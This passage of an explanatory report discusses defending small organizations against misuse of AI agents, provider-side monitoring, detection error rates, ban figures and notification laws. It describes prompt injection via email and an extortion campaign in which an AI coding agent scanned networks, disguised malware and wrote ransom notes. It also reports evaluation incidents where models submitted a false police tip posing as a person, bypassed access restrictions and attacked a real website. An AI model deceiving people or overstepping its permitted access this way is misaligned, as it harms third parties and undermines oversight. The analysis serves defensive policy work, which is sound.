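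The approval must happen outside the agent's control. An agent deceived by a criminal's email might describe the payment as a routine transfer to the usual supplier. The manager should therefore see the account details from the bank or the payment software, along with a note that the account is new. The manager still has to phone the supplier, because the default only provides an opportunity to check.

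Cutting an agent off from the web wouldn't stop attacks that arrive by email, because the agent still has to read the mailbox. A vendor could split the work between two agents. One would read messages from strangers and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a patient's name and preferred appointment time. The other would act on the form without seeing the original message. This would greatly limit what a hidden instruction could achieve, but the system would handle unusual requests badly, because the form would have no field for details such as a patient's fear of needles.

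Customers may also be less willing to keep these limits than a second login factor. Confirming a login takes a few seconds and leaves the email account just as useful, but an agent that can't send email may lack a feature the customer bought it for. Some OpenClaw users switched off a safety check because they wanted to reach their assistant from elsewhere.

A strict default can prevent fewer losses than a mild one if more customers turn it off. Suppose a strict set of limits would prevent 90% of the losses that agents cause, but half of customers turn it off. It would then prevent about 45% of losses overall. A milder set that prevents 60% of losses would prevent 57% overall if 95% of customers kept it. Vendors could find the right balance by publishing how many customers keep each setting, as Microsoft did for its security defaults.

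The practice might also need different limits for different tasks. An agent that books appointments could send confirmations by itself, because a fixed message to a patient's existing address can do little harm, but a person would have to approve anything with an attachment. The vendor would only have to design these limits once. Without them, each practice manager has to either block almost everything the agent can do or allow all of it.

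## Monitoring by the companies that run the models

Provider-side monitoring means that a model provider checks how people use its models, then blocks requests, bans accounts or warns others. Limits on an AI agent protect the customer who uses it, but they do not stop a criminal who pays for the same model from using it against other people. The provider receives every request that criminal sends, so it may learn of the crime before the victim does.

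### Seventeen organizations in a month

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

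The criminal set the goals, and the agent did much of the work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through the victims' networks, and disguised malicious programs so that security software would miss them. It sorted the stolen files, which included patient information and bank details. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and used figures from those records in the ransom notes it wrote.

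The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, though Anthropic mentions some above $500,000 in its summary of the case. Even the lowest was about twice the median insurance claim from small American firms. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay.

The report includes an illustrative "profit plan" for exploiting an organization funded by donations, either by selling its donor list or by threatening major donors individually. The FortiBleed operators skipped some organizations like this, but a criminal whose agent reads every file may find something to sell even at a charity with no money.

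Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier (an automatic filter) for this kind of activity, and sent technical details to partners. It didn't disclose how it first noticed the criminal, how many victims paid, or whether anyone warned them.

A quicker ban might have protected some of the 17 organizations. If the break-ins were spread evenly over 30 days, a ban on day 10 would have come after about six of them and might have spared the other 11 organizations, unless the criminal had moved to another model.

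### How a provider finds a criminal

Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public information, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. If a criminal were using a hosted model against the dental practice, the process might go like this:

1. A classifier scores the criminal's requests for signs of misuse. It may block a request at once or flag the account for review.
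2. The provider looks for related accounts, for instance ones with the same payment details, because a gang may have dozens.
3. An investigator reads enough of the activity to judge what the users were doing and, if possible, who they are.
4. The provider bans the whole group and tries to keep it from coming back.
5. It sends warning signs, such as the internet addresses the criminals used, to other companies and the authorities.
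6. Engineers use the case to improve the classifiers.

Identity checks can make it harder for a banned user to return. Anthropic was introducing them for a few uses in 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

AI companies often learn about misuse of their models from outside sources. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic found many of the accounts behind a North Korean employment fraud through public reporting, and more through private exchanges with other companies. The dental practice can't supply such a lead, because victims seldom know which model the criminal used, or whether the criminal used one at all.

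Monitoring should work best against criminals who use agents. An agent that searches a victim's network sends the results back to the model, so the provider may receive the victim's name, passwords and files, whereas a person who asks a chatbot how to search a network reveals little about the target. The later, more complex stages of an attack leave the provider with the clearest evidence, and Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in those stages when it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

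False invoices are much harder to spot, because honest suppliers also write polite messages about new bank details every day. Unless the rest of the account looks suspicious, a provider that blocked requests for such messages would mostly block legitimate users.

### A hundred criminals among a million accounts

Criminals are rare among a provider's customers, which makes even a very good detector wrong most of the time. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to criminals. Its detector catches 99% of the criminals and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. It then flags 99 criminals and about 5,000 honest customers:

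share of flagged accounts that are criminal = 99 ÷ (99 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

An investigator who spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 5,100 flagged accounts would need 850 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. In that time, the criminal in the extortion case would have reached about 80 more organizations at a rate of 17 a month.

The provider could make the detector stricter. If it flagged only 0.01% of honest customers and caught 60 of the 100 criminals, the list would shrink to 160 accounts, more than a third of them criminal. The other 40 criminals would carry on. A provider needs a strict detector if it bans accounts automatically, but can use a looser one if it has many investigators.

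It could also run a second check on the flagged accounts. If that check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave 98 criminals and only 25 honest customers. This is the best argument that monitoring can work at scale, but it depends on that independence.

### Security workers on the wrong list

Honest security workers are likely to set off both checks, because their work resembles an attack. In the extortion case, the criminal claimed in a standing note to Claude Code to be an authorized security tester for companies with support contracts. An IT contractor that looks after 300 dental practices could truthfully make the same claim.

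Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 wrongly flagged accounts belong to security workers, and the second check flags all of them again. The final list would contain 98 criminals, 1,000 security workers and about 20 other customers. Fewer than one in eleven would be a criminal, even though each check catches 99% of the criminals it examines.

A ban on the contractor's account would also affect its clients. If the contractor was using the model to work out how an intruder got into one practice, it would have to finish by hand while 299 other practices waited. A large security company can probably reach someone at the provider by phone. The contractor can appeal, or apply in advance for vetted access if it knows the program exists.

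Reviewers also have to read customers' data. At a 0.5% error rate, they would open the accounts of about five in every 1,000 honest dental practices and might read letters about patients. A provider could show reviewers only the suspicious passages, but they would struggle to tell a security test from a crime without the surrounding text.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

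| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These totals are a poor measure of crime against small organizations because they combine every reason for a ban, including use from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The study of attackers' methods includes only accounts with enough detail to analyze, so its total of 832 isn't a count of cybercriminals either.

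In 2025, Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed, and by early 2026 the share had risen to 11%. By Anthropic's own judgment, at least 42,000 of the bans from that half-year or shortly before were mistakes. If the bans that users didn't appeal were mistaken just as often, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is surely too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some innocent users must have gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

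OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Its July 2026 report on the Cambodian network estimates that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but doesn't give the number of accounts or mention any warning to the targets. Google's reports on the misuse of its Gemini models concentrate on attackers and their methods. The three companies' figures can't be combined or ranked.

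None of Anthropic's totals includes the time from a criminal's first request to the ban, but some of its case histories give a rough idea. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes one attacker who ran attacks for about three weeks on an access key stolen from a customer, and a political activist who kept going for a month on stolen keys. The report also describes attackers who went from first access to bulk theft at an enterprise software company in hours. A ban after three weeks can protect later victims, but it comes too late for a company robbed that quickly.

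Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so a gang that sends ordinary false invoices to dentists might never appear among them, even if it defrauds many dentists. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have prevented it, or there may have been misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

### Whether anyone tells the dental practice

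After stopping several criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and victims to help repair the damage. It didn't say how many victims it contacted or whether it did so before the thefts.

Small organizations may have been among the victims without being contacted directly. One of these criminals broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its customers. Another attack on a software supplier reached thousands of organizations. If the target had been the supplier of the dental practice's records software, Anthropic would most likely have contacted the supplier, and the practice would have had to wait for the supplier to pass the news on. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a supplier to notify the practice without undue delay if patients' data has leaked.

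Anthropic could probably have identified many of the victims in the August 2025 case, since it counted them and the sample ransom notes it published address the victims' executives by name. Finding the right person to tell is harder, and a practice manager who gets an urgent email about a break-in from an unfamiliar AI company has good reason to suspect a scam and delete it.

Government warning services have more credibility. NCSC runs a free one called Early Warning. Organizations register their domain names and fixed internet addresses, and NCSC notifies them if its information sources show signs of an intrusion there. But organizations have to know about the service and sign up, and few small businesses look to NCSC for advice. A practice with an ordinary broadband connection and cloud email may also have no fixed address to register.

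The US agency CISA warns organizations about ransomware attacks without requiring them to register. Researchers and companies tell it about early signs of an attack, and CISA staff contact the victim, ideally in the hours or days before the criminals lock its data. CISA sent more than 1,200 of these notices in 2023. This design is better for a dental practice than one that requires registration, because agency staff find the practice's phone number and call. It also needs more staff, and the government has cut CISA's workforce since 2023.

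AI providers could report victims to both services. If each of the 832 accounts had reached 17 victims, as the extortionist did, the providers would have had about 14,000 organizations to report in a year, or roughly 39 a day. That is almost 12 times the number of notices that CISA sent in 2023. The real number may be far smaller because many of those accounts probably never reached a victim, though other banned accounts would add to it.

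### Stolen keys, other models and private copies

An access key is a long password that lets a customer's software use an AI model. A criminal who steals one can use the model for free, sell the key, and avoid being identified, because the provider's records list the activity under the customer's name. Anthropic found that when ShinyHunters affiliates came across victims' keys, they switched to using those keys for their attacks.

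A criminal might use the key from the dental practice's appointment agent to attack someone else, leaving the practice with the bill. The provider might then detect the attack and ban the practice, and the agent would stop answering patients. Small customers are also natural targets for sellers of discounted access. Anthropic describes one reseller that offered cheap Claude access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. A practice is safer buying from the provider or an authorized seller.

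OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may also use different AI models at different points in an operation, as the attacker who broke into 600 firewalls did. One company's model might then be asked to tidy up a spreadsheet and another's to write a polite letter, and neither company could tell that the spreadsheet lists stolen patient records. Sharing warning signs helps only if the companies do it quickly and record the signs in a compatible form.

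Nobody monitors an open-weight model that a criminal runs on a private computer. As with liability, stricter monitoring of hosted models will push some criminals toward open-weight ones. Monitoring still has value, since many criminals use hosted models, perhaps because they are stronger or easier to set up. But if detected misuse falls, a provider can't tell from its own records whether criminals have stopped or have switched to open-weight models.

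### A false tip in Philadelphia

Providers also have to monitor their own agents. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and that the model submitted a false tip there about an unsolved homicide. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model posing as a person who might know something about the case.

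Anthropic told Philadelphia police on October 7 that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to their unsolved murder website 81 days earlier, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had treated the tip as spam, so it did little practical harm, but they called the delay in telling them unacceptable.

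Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the impact minimal.

Anthropic had found more serious incidents over the summer, in tests of its models' hacking skills. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic began reviewing the records only on July 23. A configuration error gave internet access to models that had been told they were in a simulation, and one of them attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic notified everyone affected. In a letter from the Office of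 Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anybody had noticed unusual activity before July 23 and who was responsible for checking the network logs.

Four cases in 481 million records is about one in 120 million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of the records would have produced about 2.4 million false alarms, so the search was difficult even for a company that held all the evidence.

The delays are still a poor sign for small victims. Anthropic knew which account was responsible in each case because it owned the account, and no criminal was trying to hide anything. However, the hacking tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally apply to customers, so Anthropic's checks on paying users may be faster. The Philadelphia police learned what had happened, but a clinic that gets a false message through its website may never find out that a model wrote it.

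### Voluntary monitoring and legal duties

Most of this monitoring is voluntary. Anthropic lists checks on the use of its released models among its voluntary commitments. It could publish less next year, or take longer to investigate, without breaking the law.

American law requires online providers to report child abuse material to a national center when they learn of it, though it doesn't require them to search for it. Anthropic sent 15,079 of these reports in the first half of 2026. No similar rule requires it to report break-ins that criminals carry out with its models, and it publishes no comparable number for the organizations affected.

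Several laws come closer, but each leaves out most small victims:

| Law | What the provider has to do | What a small victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Track serious incidents involving the most powerful models and report them to the Commission's AI Office | No direct warning |
| EU Digital Services Act | Publish reports on moderation for some features of Claude.ai | A way to report misuse, if the victim knows which service to contact |
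| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days | No direct warning |

California's law is aimed at catastrophes, and financial damage generally counts only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it. At a loss of $60,000 per dental practice, one incident would have to hit about 17,000 practices to reach that threshold. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports for the European services it covers, but a dental practice that is attacked may not be a user of the model that the criminal chose.

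A general duty to monitor would stop careful providers from losing customers to careless ones. It could also make every provider ban users more readily, because a regulator would notice a missed criminal sooner than a wrongly banned IT contractor. Lawmakers would have to set rules for errors and appeals as well as for detection, and none of these rules would apply to privately run models.

A duty to warn would be narrower and easier to justify. It could apply only when a provider's investigators have already concluded that a criminal broke into an identifiable organization. The provider would then have a day or two to tell a government warning service, which would contact the victim. Providers would not have to read more of their customers' messages, and an honest security tester would not be harmed if the service called a client that had already agreed to the test. Providers might investigate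 less so that they have less to report, so the duty would work better with some outside check on their investigations.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to independently review incidents from Anthropic's own tests, but nobody outside the companies yet measures how many criminal customers their monitoring misses. An auditor could open 100 ordinary accounts, run simulated attacks from them against networks it owns, and record how many the provider catches and how soon. If the provider caught 90, its true rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. The auditor could also reexamine a random sample of bans, which would give contractors a better estimate of their risk of being wrongly banned than the number of successful appeals does.
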